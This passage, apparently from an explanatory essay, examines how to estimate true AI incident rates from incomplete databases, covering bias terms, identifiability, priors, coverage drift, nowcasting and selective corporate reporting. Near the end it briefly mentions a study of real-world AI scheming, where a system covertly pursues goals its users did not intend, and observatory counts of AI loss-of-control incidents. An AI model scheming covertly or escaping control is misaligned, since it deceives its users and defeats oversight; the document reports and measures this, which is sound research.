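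Even estimates based on a leaked official register depend on assumptions. Meduza's *A leak from Russia's federal statistics agency made it possible to estimate* (2026) compares four analyses of the leaked records. Their counts of registered military deaths ranged from 474,000 to 499,000, depending on how they classified unclear cases. Estimates of the full toll ranged from 611,000 to more than 720,000, mainly because each outlet used a different model for deaths not yet registered.

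### What carries over to AI incidents

Radford and colleagues do not discuss AI, so what follows is an inference from comparing their sources with the sources of AI incident data.

Most of the model's structure would transfer to AI incidents. Grouping claims by originator would put MIT's tracker and the Our World in Data chart under the AI Incident Database. Types of harm could replace tanks and helicopters, with a bias term for each combination of source and harm. The terms for ranges would also be useful, because a single database entry can represent an uncertain number of people, as the entries about self-harm did. The model would also need exposure figures, and any error in them would directly affect the estimated rate.

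The OECD's large monitor could also dominate the estimated trend, just as Ukrainian claims dominated the data on the war, unless the model allows for enough extra scatter.

The prior centred on zero does not transfer well to AI incidents. Russia and Ukraine had opposite reasons to distort the number of Russian dead, so the truth probably lay between their claims. In September 2022 they claimed 5,937 and 55,510 deaths. A simple model that used only those claims, gave them equal weight and centred both biases on zero would estimate about 18,000. That is plausible, given some 24,000 deaths by the end of the year, but partly luck, because errors in opposite directions need not be equally large.

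Public sources of AI incidents mostly err in the same direction, toward undercounting. Companies and their critics have opposing interests, but a critic can raise the count in a database only by supplying a documented case, whereas a defence ministry can announce any total it likes. Duplicates and hazards can inflate a database's count, but missing incidents will usually far outnumber them for harms that rarely become public.

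War datasets compiled from published reports of individual events show a similar pattern. Vesco, Randahl and colleagues (2026), in *The underreported death toll of wars*, conclude that the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a major academic record of armed conflict, tends to underestimate deaths. To correct for this, they surveyed the people who code its data and built a statistical model of the plausible number of deaths behind each recorded figure.

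In the invented example of AI errors in medical records, two databases listed 40 and 20 of 10,000 errors. The same simple model would give an estimate of about 28 errors. A model for AI incidents could centre the bias terms on a negative number instead, which Radford and colleagues' framework allows. If the modeller assumed that a typical database lists 1% of errors, the estimate would be about 2,800, so the modeller would need evidence from outside the two databases to choose that percentage.

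## What can counts from several sources determine on their own?

If one database lists 40 errors and another lists 20, we cannot work out from those counts the percentage needed to correct them. More databases or more years of entries would not change this, because a model with a bias term for each source fits any set of counts equally well whatever true rate we assume.

Suppose sources A, B and C record 100, 400 and 1,600 incidents in one year. If 400 incidents occurred, A missed three quarters of them, B's total was correct, and C overstated the total fourfold, perhaps by counting duplicates and hazards. If 8,000 occurred, A recorded 1.25% of them, B 5% and C 20%.

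| Source | Count | Bias term if 400 occurred | Bias term if 8,000 occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −1.4 | −4.4 |
| B | 400 | 0 | −3.0 |
| C | 1,600 | +1.4 | −1.6 |

Raising the true number from 400 to 8,000 adds 3.0 to its logarithm. If every bias term falls by 3.0 to compensate, the expected counts stay at 100, 400 and 1,600.

### Why no amount of data fixes the level

The general proof takes one line. Choose any number $c$, add it to the log rate in every month, and subtract it from every source's bias term. The expected count for source $s$ in month $t$ then becomes

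$$\log E_t + (\log \lambda_t + c) + (b_s - c) = \log E_t + \log \lambda_t + b_s = \log \mu_{s,t}.$$

The shift therefore leaves every expected count unchanged. The rate and the bias terms affect the probability of the data only through the expected counts, whether the model uses a Poisson or a negative binomial distribution. Every data set is therefore as likely after the shift as before, so the counts alone cannot identify the level of the true rate. In the example, $c$ is the logarithm of 20.

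Smoothing and pooling don't help determine the level of the true rate. A spline keeps its shape when the whole curve moves up by $c$, and the group average of the bias terms can move down by the same amount.

The proof also has a converse, which gives the good news. Suppose two sets of rates and bias terms, $(\lambda, b)$ and $(\lambda', b')$, produce the same expected count for every source in every month. Then

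$$\log \lambda'_t - \log \lambda_t = b_s - b'_s.$$

The left side does not depend on the source and the right side does not depend on the month, so both must equal a single constant, $c$. Any two explanations that fit equally well therefore differ only by $c$, and the counts identify every quantity that does not change with it. These quantities include the ratios between sources. For example, C lists 16 times as many incidents as A, whatever the true rate is. They also include the ratio of the true rates in any two months, provided that the bias terms stay constant, which coverage drift would prevent. The counts cannot identify the common bias or the level of the rate, because both change with $c$.

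The converse holds only if the sources overlap in time. If source A closed before source B opened, each would have its own free constant. A jump in entries at the changeover could then reflect either more incidents or a more thorough source. A third source that ran through both periods would link A and B.

A more detailed model can have more free constants. If each combination of source and harm has its own bias term, the proof applies to each type of harm separately, so we can no longer tell from the counts which type is more common. In the earlier invented example, a database gained more entries about robotaxi crashes than about biased credit scores, although there were 10,000 times as many biased scores. A model with a single bias term per source avoids the extra constants, but only by assuming that each source captures all harms equally well.

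### The case of a single source

Moreno and Girón published the one-source version of this result in 1998. Sarabia and Shahtahmassebi (2015), in *Bayesian Estimation of Incomplete Data Using Conditionally Specified Priors*, give a short derivation, which also proves the earlier statement that recorded counts follow a Poisson distribution. If $\lambda$ is the expected number of events and $\theta$ the reporting probability, the probability of $y$ recorded events is a sum over all the true numbers $x$ that could have produced them:

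$$P(y) = \sum_{x \ge y} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^x}{x!}\binom{x}{y}\theta^y(1-\theta)^{x-y} = \frac{e^{-\lambda\theta}(\lambda\theta)^y}{y!}.$$

After the summation, $\lambda$ and $\theta$ appear only as a product. As Stoner and colleagues put it, the likelihood is therefore constant along every curve where $\lambda\theta$ is constant.

A vague prior does not solve the problem. According to Bradshaw and Blei, Moreno and Girón showed that a uniform prior on the reporting probability and a standard uninformative prior on the rate give an infinite posterior mean for the rate. For source A, if the prior is flat on the logarithm of the rate, the posterior for the reporting probability is the same as its uniform prior, and the expected number of incidents is about 100 divided by that probability. This number has a median of 200 and a 5% chance of exceeding 2,000, and very large values remain plausible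 enough to make its mean infinite. *Bias Correction in Clustered Underreported Data* (de Oliveira, Argiento and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason such models usually need strong extra information about reporting in every area they cover.

One of Stoner and colleagues' simulations looks like an exception. They generated counts for 100 places with a typical reporting probability of 50%, then fitted a model whose prior was centred on about 65%, and the posterior moved towards the correct value. This is probably because they modelled the reporting probability with an S-shaped curve that flattens near 100%. With that curve, the effect on the counts of any characteristic that influences reporting depends on how complete reporting already is. The extra information therefore comes from the assumed shape of the curve. It would hardly help with AI incidents, because at capture probabilities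 around 1% the curve is almost exactly exponential, so a change in its level has the same effect on the counts as a change in the true rate.

Even a formally identified model can give estimates too imprecise to use. Gustafson (2005), in *On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability and Prior Information*, considers two imperfect tests for an exposure, given to 2,000 people from two groups. His model is identified only if the exposure is more common in one group than in the other. When the true shares are 25% and 35%, he calculates that estimates of the overall share, 30%, are typically off by about 12 percentage points, even though every assumption of the model holds.

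### How a prior produces the answer 400

A model that centres its bias terms on zero does give a definite estimate for the three sources. Suppose the modeller treats the bias terms as independent draws from a normal distribution with an average of zero and a spread of ln 4, so that sources are typically wrong by a factor of up to four in either direction. The prior on the logarithm of the true number is flat. Each log count is then the log of the truth plus an independent error. (Chance adds an error of at most 0.1 to each log count, which is small enough to ignore.) The posterior for the log of the truth is centred on the average log count, which corresponds to 400, and its standard deviation is

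$$\frac{\ln 4}{\sqrt{3}} = 0.80.$$

With three sources, the 95% interval runs from about 83 to 1,920 incidents. With twelve sources that have the same average and spread, it shrinks to about 183 to 877. If 8,000 incidents occurred, the nine extra sources have narrowed the interval around a wrong estimate.

Since 400 and 8,000 fit the counts equally well, the model assigns 400 a higher probability only because of the prior. With three sources, the prior density of the bias terms is about 1,100 times higher if the true count is 400 than if it is 8,000. With twelve sources, it is more than a trillion times higher. The ratio grows because the modeller has assumed that each new source's bias term is an independent draw centred on zero, and the model multiplies the prior densities of these terms together as if they were evidence.

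Estimating the spread from the data gives an interval that includes 8,000 only when there are few sources. With a standard vague prior on the spread, three sources give an interval from about 13 to 12,500, because three are too few to estimate a spread well. With twelve sources, the interval is about 166 to 965, which excludes 8,000.

Researchers sometimes openly assume that the biases average zero, because they have to fix the level of the estimates somehow. In *A Bayesian hierarchical model for combining multiple data sources*, Parsons, Niu and Bao (2020) combined two methods to estimate how many people injected drugs in Ukrainian cities between 2007 and 2015. The multiplier method divides the number of people who use a service, such as a drug treatment programme, by the share of drug users who say in a survey that they use it. The network method asks members of the general public how many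 drug users they know. Parsons and colleagues required the average biases of the two methods to cancel out, "due to identifiability".

Their model put the bias of the multiplier method at −0.61, with a 95% interval from −0.93 to −0.27, which makes the bias of the network method +0.61. The data therefore show that the network method gives figures about 3.4 times as high as the multiplier method's, but the equal split of that gap is an assumption. If the multiplier method were unbiased, the true number of drug users would be 46% lower than the model's estimate. If the network method were unbiased, the true number would be 84% higher. Parsons and colleagues note that people hide stigmatised behaviour from acquaintances, which should make the network method undercount. Under the constraint, the method is nevertheless taken to overcount, because its figures were the higher ones.

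### What a common bias does to the interval

A more realistic model splits each bias term into a part that all sources share and a part of its own:

$$b_s = c + u_s, \qquad c \sim \text{Normal}(m_c, \sigma_{\text{common}}), \qquad u_s \sim \text{Normal}(0, \tau).$$

Here $c$ is the common bias, $m_c$ is the modeller's best guess at it, and $\tau$ is the spread between sources. Averaging the log counts of $S$ sources gives

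$$\text{average log count} = \log N + c + \bar u,$$

where $N$ is the true number of incidents and $\bar u$ is the average of the sources' own biases. The variance of $\bar u$ is $\tau^2/S$, because independent errors partly cancel. But $c$ is the same in every source, so averaging leaves it untouched. With a flat prior on the log level, the posterior standard deviation of $\log N$ is therefore

$$\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{common}}^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{S}}.$$

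More sources can shrink the second term toward zero, but they cannot reduce the standard deviation below $\sigma_{\text{common}}$. More months of data from the same sources would help even less, because they would reduce only the chance error, which the formula leaves out.

The next table gives 95% intervals for the true number when the geometric mean of the counts is 400 and the spread between sources is ln 4. In the last two columns, the common bias also has a spread of ln 4. It is centred on zero in one column and on −2.3 in the other. A centre of −2.3 means that a typical source records a tenth of the true number.

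| Sources | No common bias | Common bias centred on 0 | Common bias centred on −2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83 to 1,920 | 17 to 9,200 | 170 to 92,000 |
| 12 | 183 to 877 | 24 to 6,800 | 240 to 68,000 |
| 100 | 305 to 525 | 26 to 6,100 | 260 to 61,000 |
| Unlimited | exactly 400 | 26 to 6,100 | 260 to 61,000 |

Without a common bias term, the model's estimate narrows to 400 as sources are added. With one, going from 100 sources to an unlimited number does not visibly change the estimate. But adding a common bias term is not enough by itself. If its prior is centred on zero, the estimate from twelve sources still excludes 8,000, because that count would require a common bias of −3.0, more than two standard deviations from zero. The shared filters in the invented medical-record example produced a common bias of −4.8, which this prior would almost rule out.

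The same limit applies to combining expert forecasts or any other information whose errors are correlated. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. When the common bias and the sources' own biases have equal spreads, as in the table, the errors of any two sources have a correlation of 0.5. Three such sources are equivalent to 1.5 independent sources with the same total spread. Twelve are equivalent to 1.8, and no number of them is equivalent to more than 2.

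We can estimate $\tau$ from the counts, because $\tau$ describes differences between sources. The counts contain no information about $\sigma_{\text{common}}$, so the modeller has to choose it. For the same reason, agreement between sources is weak evidence that they are right. If A, B and C had recorded 390, 400 and 410 incidents, a model with independent biases would estimate a tiny spread and put the true number within several per cent of 400. But the sources would have produced the same counts if 8,000 incidents had occurred and each source had captured about 5% of them, for example because all three relied on the same news reports.

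### What the posterior then contains

Statisticians call a model *partially identified* if even unlimited data would narrow the quantity of interest only to a range of values. Gustafson (2011), in *On the Behaviour of Bayesian Credible Intervals in Partially Identified Models*, gives the example of a trait that a test sometimes misclassifies. Suppose 30% of a population test positive, and the test is right for at least 80% of the people with the trait and at least 80% of those without it. By his formula, between 12.5% and 37.5% of the population have the trait. Testing more people would not narrow this range, which he calls the *identification region*.

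To study how a Bayesian model behaves inside such a region, Gustafson rewrites its parameters in two parts, one identified and one unidentified. The identified part fully determines the distribution of the data, so the unidentified part has no further effect on the data once the identified part is known. As data accumulate, the posterior for the identified part shrinks to a point, and the posterior for the unidentified part becomes its prior conditional on that point. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) makes the same division, with the data locating the region and the prior determining everything within it.

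The data from the three sources identify the expected counts of 100, 400 and 1,600, but not the common bias. With a flat prior on the log level, the posterior for the common bias is identical to its prior. The uncertainty about the true number consists of that same prior, shifted to a different centre, plus any uncertainty remaining from the sources' own biases.

*Problematic Posteriors*, a chapter in the guide to the Bayesian modelling program Stan, shows the same thing by estimating the average of 100 data points as the sum of two parameters. Without priors, the range for one of the parameters ran from about −2,300 to 6,000, and the program ran poorly. With normal priors that had a standard deviation of 10, the range was −12 to 12 and the program ran much better. The estimate of the sum was 0.16 in both cases. With the priors, each parameter had a standard deviation of 7.1, which is what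 the two priors imply once the sum is known (10 divided by the square root of 2). So a model can run smoothly and return a finite interval for a parameter even when the data provide no information about it.

Comparing the prior with the posterior is not a safe test either. Suppose a modeller has unlimited sources that average 400 and believes that the common bias is around zero, with a spread of ln 4. She also believes, on other grounds, that about 8,000 incidents occurred, with the same spread. Her posterior will be centred on about 1,800 incidents and a common bias of −1.5. The data determine only that the log of the true count and the common bias add up to the log of 400. Her estimate of the bias moved because her two priors could not both be right given that sum, and the model adjusted both equally because their spreads were equal. If she had been more confident about the bias, with a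 spread of ln 2, the same data would have given about 730 incidents.

### A floor under the truth

Counts can set a minimum for the true number if the modeller knows something about how a source works. If C lists only real incidents and lists each one once, at least 1,600 incidents occurred, and the estimate of 400 is impossible. If C might list each incident up to 1.5 times on average, the minimum falls to about 1,070. This assumption about C is far easier to check than one about unrecorded incidents, because an editor can look through C's entries for duplicates and hazards.

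The counts set a floor but no ceiling, and the estimate above the floor depends on the prior. With a floor of 1,600 and a flat prior on the log of the true number, a uniform prior on C's capture probability gives a median of 3,200 incidents. A prior that is uniform on the logarithm of that probability, between 0.1% and 100%, makes 0.1% to 1% as likely as 10% to 100% and gives a median of about 51,000. Both priors sound neutral, and both fit the data perfectly.

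Gustafson (2011), in *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models*, asked whether the shape of the posterior within the identification region is useful. In some models the data influence this shape slightly. In his example of a clinical trial where some patients ignore their assigned treatment, using all the information in the data, rather than only the limits of the region, raised the posterior density at the true value by about 2.4%. The prior contributed much more, but Gustafson measured its contribution by drawing the true values from that same prior, so the benefit depends on the prior being right.

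The same condition applies to the 95% in a 95% interval. In an ordinary identified model with plenty of data, such an interval contains the truth in about 95% of repeated data sets, whatever the truth is. Gustafson points out that in a partially identified model the interval settles on a fixed range, which contains the truth either in every data set or in none. The 95% holds only as an average over truths drawn from the prior. In the table above, unlimited sources and a common bias centred on zero gave an interval from 26 to 6,100, which contains the truth whenever the shared error is smaller than about 15-fold. If 8,000 incidents occurred, the shared error is 20-fold and the interval misses the truth in every data set.

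### The case for using such a model anyway

Many Bayesians do not see this as a defect. San Martin and Gonzalez (2010) quote the statistician Dennis Lindley's 1971 remark that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach". They also quote Poirier's later argument that the analysis is always possible with a proper prior on all the parameters. This is mathematically correct. The posterior is exactly what someone with that prior should believe after seeing the counts, but whether anyone else should believe it depends on the reasons for the prior.

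I think Greenland (2010) makes a more practical argument in *Relaxation Penalties and Priors for Plausible Modeling of Nonidentified Bias Sources*, drawing on epidemiology, where hidden biases are routine.

A conventional analysis that ignores a bias also uses a prior, which assumes the bias is exactly zero. Greenland objects that no informed observer believes this. Using a plausible range of biases instead represents the uncertainty more honestly, even though the data cannot confirm the range. He adds that without identification, every analysis becomes part of a sensitivity analysis, so a single model's result is only one example of what someone might plausibly infer.

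The prior can be approximate. In Stoner and colleagues' simulations, the 95% intervals for the true counts remained reliable unless the prior on the reporting rate was both narrow and far from the correct value. A modeller who is unsure of the reporting rate can use a wider prior, but the interval for the true count will also be wider.

A wide interval can still be enough for a decision. Under the prior that centres the common bias on −2.3 with a spread of ln 4, the posterior for the true number with unlimited sources has a median of 4,000 and a 95% interval from 260 to 61,000. If a regulator would act on anything above 1,000 incidents, the model gives an 84% probability that the true number exceeds that. The regulator can then ask whether the evidence for the prior is good enough to act on, which is more useful than asking whether 400 is an accurate count.

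The ratios between sources are useful even without a prior on the common bias. If C shut down, multiplying A's entries by 16 would give a reasonable estimate of what C would have listed, as long as neither source's bias changed. Only one constant is missing, so knowing the fraction of incidents that one source captures is enough to calculate the fraction for every other source. If an audit found that A captures 1.25% of incidents, we could infer that B captures 5%, C captures 20%, and about 8,000 incidents occurred. An error in the audit would carry over in full. If A really captures 2.5%, the true number is 4,000.

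## Can the trend be recovered when coverage changes?

Estimating a trend takes less information than estimating a level. If a source captures the same share of incidents in two years, that share cancels when we divide one year's count by the other's. If a database's yearly entries rise from 100 to 150, this implies that incidents grew by 50%, whether the constant share is 1% or 30%. Dividing the ratio of the counts by the ratio of exposure in the two years then gives the ratio of the true rates. Mengesha and colleagues use this argument to defend their method, on the condition that the measurement protocol stays fixed.

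In the self-harm example, matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold while the estimated harm rose only 1.7-fold, so the biases were not stable. A fixed protocol for searching the database could not have prevented this mismatch, because it does not affect which stories journalists write.

Errors can also cancel in part. Suppose the logarithm of each year's estimate has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the two errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The error in the logarithm of growth then has a standard deviation of

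$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

Mengesha and colleagues gave each harm estimate a 95% interval from half to twice its value and drew the two years' errors independently, which sets their correlation, $\rho$, to zero. On that assumption, harm in 2025 could have been from 0.6 to 4.4 times its 2024 level. With a correlation of 0.9, the range would shrink to between 1.2 and 2.3 times. Mengesha and colleagues argue that errors shared by both years cancel, but their simulation leaves this out and so may overstate the uncertainty in the trend. Not all of their errors are stable, however. OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so any mistake in applying its figures to other chatbots affects the second year's estimate more.

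Even if the capture probability for each kind of harm is constant, the database total can grow at a different rate from the true number of incidents. In the earlier invented example, robotaxi crashes made up 81 of the database's 171 entries. If crashes doubled and nothing else changed, the total would rise by 47%, but the true number of incidents would rise by only 0.01%. TIME reported uneven growth in real data too. When an AI tool sorted incidents by type of risk, the rise differed between domains.

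### Drift that all sources share

When capture probabilities change, each source's bias term needs a date as well as a name. The growth in the expected count of source $s$ between two periods becomes

$$\Delta\log\mu_s = \Delta\log E + \Delta\log\lambda + \Delta b_s,$$

where $\Delta$ means the change from the first period to the second. The last term is the coverage drift.

When biases are constant, we can shift one number $c$ between the true rate and the bias terms without affecting the counts. When biases drift, we can shift a different number each month, so any path of the true rate fits the counts perfectly if the biases of all sources follow a matching path in the opposite direction. The counts still identify the *relative drift*, or how much one source's capture changed compared with another's. They also identify the sum of true growth and drift for each source, but not how to divide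 that sum.

Suppose exposure stays the same, source A's count grows by 100% and source B's by 20%. A's capture must have risen by 67% relative to B's, because 2 divided by 1.2 is 1.67. To estimate true growth, a modeller has to say how much each source tends to drift. If both drifts are independent, centred on zero and have the same variance, the best estimate is the plain average of the two log growth figures:

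$$\tfrac12(\ln 2 + \ln 1.2) = 0.44,$$

which is growth of 55%. If A's drift has three times the variance of B's, A gets a quarter of the weight and the estimate falls to 36%.

| Assumption | True growth | Change in A's capture | Change in B's capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal drift variances | 55% | +29% | −23% |
| A's variance three times B's | 36% | +47% | −12% |
| Equal variances, and all capture rises by half | 3% | +94% | +16% |

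All three rows fit the counts exactly. In the last row, newspapers might have started covering a larger share of AI failures, which would have raised both counts.

Even modest drifts create large uncertainty. If each source typically drifts by about 35% a year (a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale), the 95% interval around the 55% estimate runs from 2% to 135%. Adding a drift of the same size shared by all sources widens the interval to between −25% and 218%, so we can no longer tell whether incidents increased. Even with unlimited sources averaging the same 55%, the shared drift would leave an interval from −14% to 179%.

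Could the data at least supply the drift variances? Two sources are not enough, because the scatter in their difference reveals only the sum of the two variances. With three sources whose drifts are independent, we can solve for each one. If $V_{AB}$ is the variance of the difference in monthly log growth between A and B, after removing chance variation, then

$$\sigma_A^2 = \tfrac12\,(V_{AB} + V_{AC} - V_{BC}).$$

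With $V_{AB} = 0.04$, $V_{AC} = 0.05$ and $V_{BC} = 0.03$, A's variance is 0.03 and B's is 0.01, which would justify the 36%.

This calculation is badly wrong when sources share news coverage. Suppose A and C are news databases that follow the same swings in press attention, with a variance of 0.05, and B is a mandatory reporting scheme that press attention doesn't affect. Each source also has its own small drift, with a variance of 0.005. A and C then agree closely, and B differs from both. The formula gives B a variance of 0.055 and the other two 0.005 each, so a model using these estimates would give B, the steadiest source, one eleventh of the weight of either database.

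### Bias terms that move from month to month

A modeller who suspects drift can give each bias term a *random walk* prior, which assumes that each month's bias equals the previous month's plus a small random step. The typical distance moved grows with the square root of the number of steps, so with monthly steps of 0.1, a source's bias moves by about 0.35 in a year.

Such priors stop the model from treating every change in one source as a change in harm. But when all sources jump together, they settle the answer almost by themselves. Let $\kappa$ be the typical monthly step in the log of the true rate, $\omega$ the step in each source's own bias and $\gamma$ the step in the common bias. If exposure is constant and we ignore chance variation in the counts, the model assigns the following share of a joint jump in $S$ sources to the true rate:

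$$\frac{\kappa^2}{\kappa^2+\gamma^2+\omega^2/S}.$$

Suppose the counts from ten sources all double in one month. A model with no common drift ($\gamma = 0$) and with $\kappa = \omega$ attributes 91% of the jump, on the log scale, to the true rate, because ten independent biases are very unlikely to move together. It therefore estimates that incidents rose by 88%. Adding a common drift with the same step size lowers the estimated rise to 39%. We cannot tell from the counts which estimate is right, because they contain no information about $\gamma$.

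A spline prior divides changes between the true rate and the biases by their speed, whatever their cause. If the modeller uses a stiff curve for the true rate and flexible curves for the biases, the model assigns slow changes to the rate and fast ones to the biases. Reversing the stiffness reverses the assignments. The first arrangement would wrongly assign journalists' gradual loss of interest in AI errors to the true rate, and a sudden increase in harm from a faulty model release to the biases.

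### Late reports and missing reports

Counts for the most recent months in a database are usually too low because some reports have yet to arrive. *Nowcasting* can correct this kind of drift by estimating the final count for a recent period from the reports received so far and the delays seen in older periods.

Suppose a database received 20% of the eventual entries for older months within the month itself, half by the end of the next month and nearly all within a year. It now has 12 entries for the current month, 30 for last month and 60 for the same month last year. Dividing 12 by 0.2 and 30 by 0.5 gives 60 for each of the two recent months, so the estimated monthly total is about the same as a year ago even though the raw counts are much lower.

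Stoner and Economou (2019), in *Multivariate Hierarchical Frameworks for Modelling Delayed Reporting in Count Data*, applied a more careful version to dengue fever in Rio de Janeiro. Health workers there must report every case, but the reports can take weeks or months to reach the national system. Stoner and Economou worked as if it were March 2013, with 114 weeks of data, and treated a week's count as final after 26 weeks. That left 88 complete weeks for learning the delays and 26 recent weeks to predict.

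Their model has one part for the final count and another for how that count divides among the delays. If the second part fixed the share of cases arriving in the first week at exactly 20%, a week in which 30% arrived early would look like an outbreak. Stoner and Economou therefore let the proportions vary at random around an average, which can itself change over time. In an AI incident database, the average could change if new staff or software sped up the work. If the share entered in the first month rose from 20% to 40% and the modeller didn't notice, the nowcast would be twice as high as it should be.

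Incidents that nobody ever reports are a different problem. Let $p$ be the chance that an incident is ever reported, and $f_d$ the share of reported incidents that arrive after a delay of $d$ months. The expected number of reports with that delay is

$$E_t\,\lambda_t\,p\,f_d, \qquad \sum_d f_d = 1.$$

We can estimate $f_d$ from old months, because nearly all their reports have arrived. The factor $p$ multiplies the number of reports at every delay equally, so the pattern of delays would look the same whether $p$ were 90% or 1%. Stoner and Economou make the same distinction when they call their target the "total observable count" and note that it may still be below the true count. They say their framework can be adapted to under-reporting, but we could not estimate $p$ from the delays alone.

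Whether an unreported incident counts as late or missing depends on how long one waits. Lawsuits can reveal an AI incident years after it happens, so for a young technology even the older months may be incomplete. The trend also depends on which date a chart uses. Atherton counts the 148 entries from May to July 2026 by the date editors added them, and a search for older cases raises such a count even if no new harm has occurred. A chart by date of occurrence avoids that problem, but its last few months need a nowcast to estimate the incidents not yet reported.

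### How coverage has changed in practice

The OECD's monitor used traditional machine learning until it switched to language models in November 2024, according to the OECD's methodology page. The count is sensitive to such a change because the monitor accepts only 10 to 30 of about 1,000 events a day. If a new model wrongly accepted 1% of the rest, it would add about ten entries a day, enough to raise the count by a third or even double it.

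Relabelling the older entries should make the two periods more comparable. However, the OECD's description of this work mentions only the incidents and hazards it had already collected. If the relabelling skips events that the old software rejected, it can remove false alarms but cannot add the incidents and hazards that the software wrongly rejected. The counts for the earlier years would then be too low, and the estimated growth since 2024 would be too high.

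One person supplied 23% of the AI Incident Database's submissions up to May 2024, so if that person had stopped and nobody had taken over, submissions would have fallen by nearly a quarter. Intake also depends on news coverage. In a roundup for February to April 2026, the database's editors write that deepfake scams remain prominent in their intake because they remain prominent in reporting (AI Incident Database, 2026). They also mention that a *Guardian* article took up their earlier analysis of deepfake fraud. The *Guardian* was the database's most common source of articles, so the database may sometimes prompt the coverage that it later counts. Any resulting drift in coverage would also affect every other collection that draws on the same newspapers.

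The Loss of Control Observatory recorded a much sharper rise. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news article about a report from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, gives 158 incidents for June 2026 and 306 for July, a rise of 148. If the posts were independent, chance would typically produce a difference of about 20. But viral stories prompt others to post, which adds scatter. With the amount used in an earlier example ($\alpha = 0.1$), differences of 100 would be ordinary.

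The choice of baseline also matters. June averaged 5.3 incidents a day, but the Observatory had already recorded a peak of 10.5 a day in March. The 30 days to 7 August averaged 11.3, only 8% above that peak. Mengesha and colleagues warn that comparing two periods treats a spike and its reversal as steady change. Here, a headline based on June and July reports a recovery from a quiet month as a doubling.

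According to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), the Observatory itself points to two other influences, which are how widely people use AI tools (exposure) and how willing they are to post about problems (capture). InternetUA also reports that a larger share of the incidents had serious consequences. This counts a little against the idea that users began posting about trivial failures. The larger share is consistent with a real increase in danger, but also with more agents having access to important files, or with users sharing only the worst stories.

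The collection is still useful for its original purpose. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) looked for real cases of *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its users or developers did not intend, because behaviour seen in laboratory tests might not occur in ordinary use. One well-documented case can show that scheming does occur in ordinary use, whatever the capture probability.

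### Does dividing by AI news remove the drift?

One way to correct for media attention is to divide the number of incidents by the amount of AI news. In a January 2026 conference talk, the OECD (2026) reported that incidents were increasing in absolute terms but stable as a share of all AI-related events in its data. By early December, the OECD reported on its monitor page that incidents had fallen as a share of AI news. This could mean that the rise in incidents is a product of publicity, but it doesn't prove it.

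The division works if extra attention raises coverage of incidents and of other AI events by the same factor. But the share also depends on how many other AI events there are to report. The invented daily figures below illustrate this.

| What changes | Incidents in the news | All AI events in the news | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 1,000 | 2.0% |
| Attention to all AI news doubles | 40 | 2,000 | 2.0% |
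| Harm doubles, and so does other AI news | 40 | 2,000 | 2.0% |
| Only harm doubles | 40 | 1,020 | 3.9% |
| Only other AI news doubles | 20 | 1,980 | 1.0% |

The second and third rows are identical, although harm is unchanged in the second and has doubled in the third. The third row is plausible, because wider use of AI produces more product launches and investments as well as more accidents. In that case, dividing by AI news removes real growth in harm along with the publicity. If AI news grows in step with use, it can serve as a rough measure of exposure, and a stable share means stable risk per use. The monitor's data can't show whether news and use grow together.

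In the last row, the share halves without any improvement in safety. This could happen if business news began to mention AI routinely, since the monitor starts from every event that Event Registry tags with concepts such as "machine learning" or "generative AI". Serious harm can also enlarge the denominator, because one accident may generate more AI news about hearings, new rules and company statements.

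Including hazards in the numerator also makes the share a less reliable measure of harm. Of the eight newest entries on the monitor's page in early December 2026, five were hazards, including a warning from the head of MI6 and Samsung's plan to unveil a humanoid robot. The number of such entries varies with public debate, much as the denominator does, so the share can stay stable while actual harm changes. A better denominator would vary with journalists' interest in AI failures but not with AI use or harm itself, whereas total AI news varies with all three.

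The OECD's paper on media trends compares themes by their share of coverage and finds that some grow, some decline, and others come and go. Comparing themes cancels any change in attention that affects them all equally, just as comparing sources cancels changes in the true rate. But a declining share need not mean fewer incidents. If reports of privacy violations stayed at 100 a month while all other reports rose from 900 to 1,900, privacy's share would fall from 10% to 5%.

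## What changes when organisations choose what to report?

The share of incidents a database records can change for reasons unrelated to how much harm occurs, such as losing a volunteer or changing software. When a company decides what to publish about its own systems, the share it reports may depend on how many incidents it has. A constant bias term can't represent this dependence, and neither can a drifting one, because it changes independently of the true rate.

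Suppose a company's investigators can write up only 100 incidents a month, or its managers tolerate only that many embarrassing reports. If use is steady, its capture probability $p_t$ falls as the true rate $\lambda_t$ rises, so that $p_t = k/\lambda_t$ for some constant $k$. The expected count is then

$$E_t\,\lambda_t\,p_t = E_t\,\lambda_t\,\frac{k}{\lambda_t} = E_t\,k,$$

and the true rate has dropped out. With 100 million conversations a month and $k$ equal to one per million, the company publishes 100 reports whether 10, 20 or 100 incidents occur per million conversations. A model with a constant bias term would conclude that the risk had not changed.

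Most cases will be less extreme. Let $\eta$ measure how strongly the reporting probability $p_t$ falls as the true rate $\lambda_t$ rises, so that $p_t$ is proportional to $\lambda_t^{-\eta}$. If the true rate doubles and exposure stays the same, the reported count changes by a factor of $2^{1-\eta}$.

| $\eta$ | Capture probability when the true rate doubles | Count |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Doubles | Quadruples |
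| 0 | Stays the same | Doubles |
| 0.5 | Falls by 29% | Rises by 41% |
| 1 | Halves | Stays the same |
| 1.5 | Falls by 65% | Falls by 29% |

Negative values are also plausible, because a company often searches its records hardest after a scandal. Its capture probability can therefore rise when its systems have become more dangerous.

With constant bias terms, the counts at least identify the growth of the true rate. They no longer do so if each source has its own unknown $\eta$. Suppose exposure is constant, source A's count grows by 20% and source B's by 44%. The counts establish only that B has grown twice as much as A on the log scale. True growth could be 20%, with B reporting a rising share of incidents. It could also be 44%, with A reporting a falling share, or 107%, with both reporting a falling share. If $\eta$ can exceed 1, even a fall in the true rate fits. To identify true growth,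 a modeller needs at least one source whose $\eta$ is known.

### The company that looks harder

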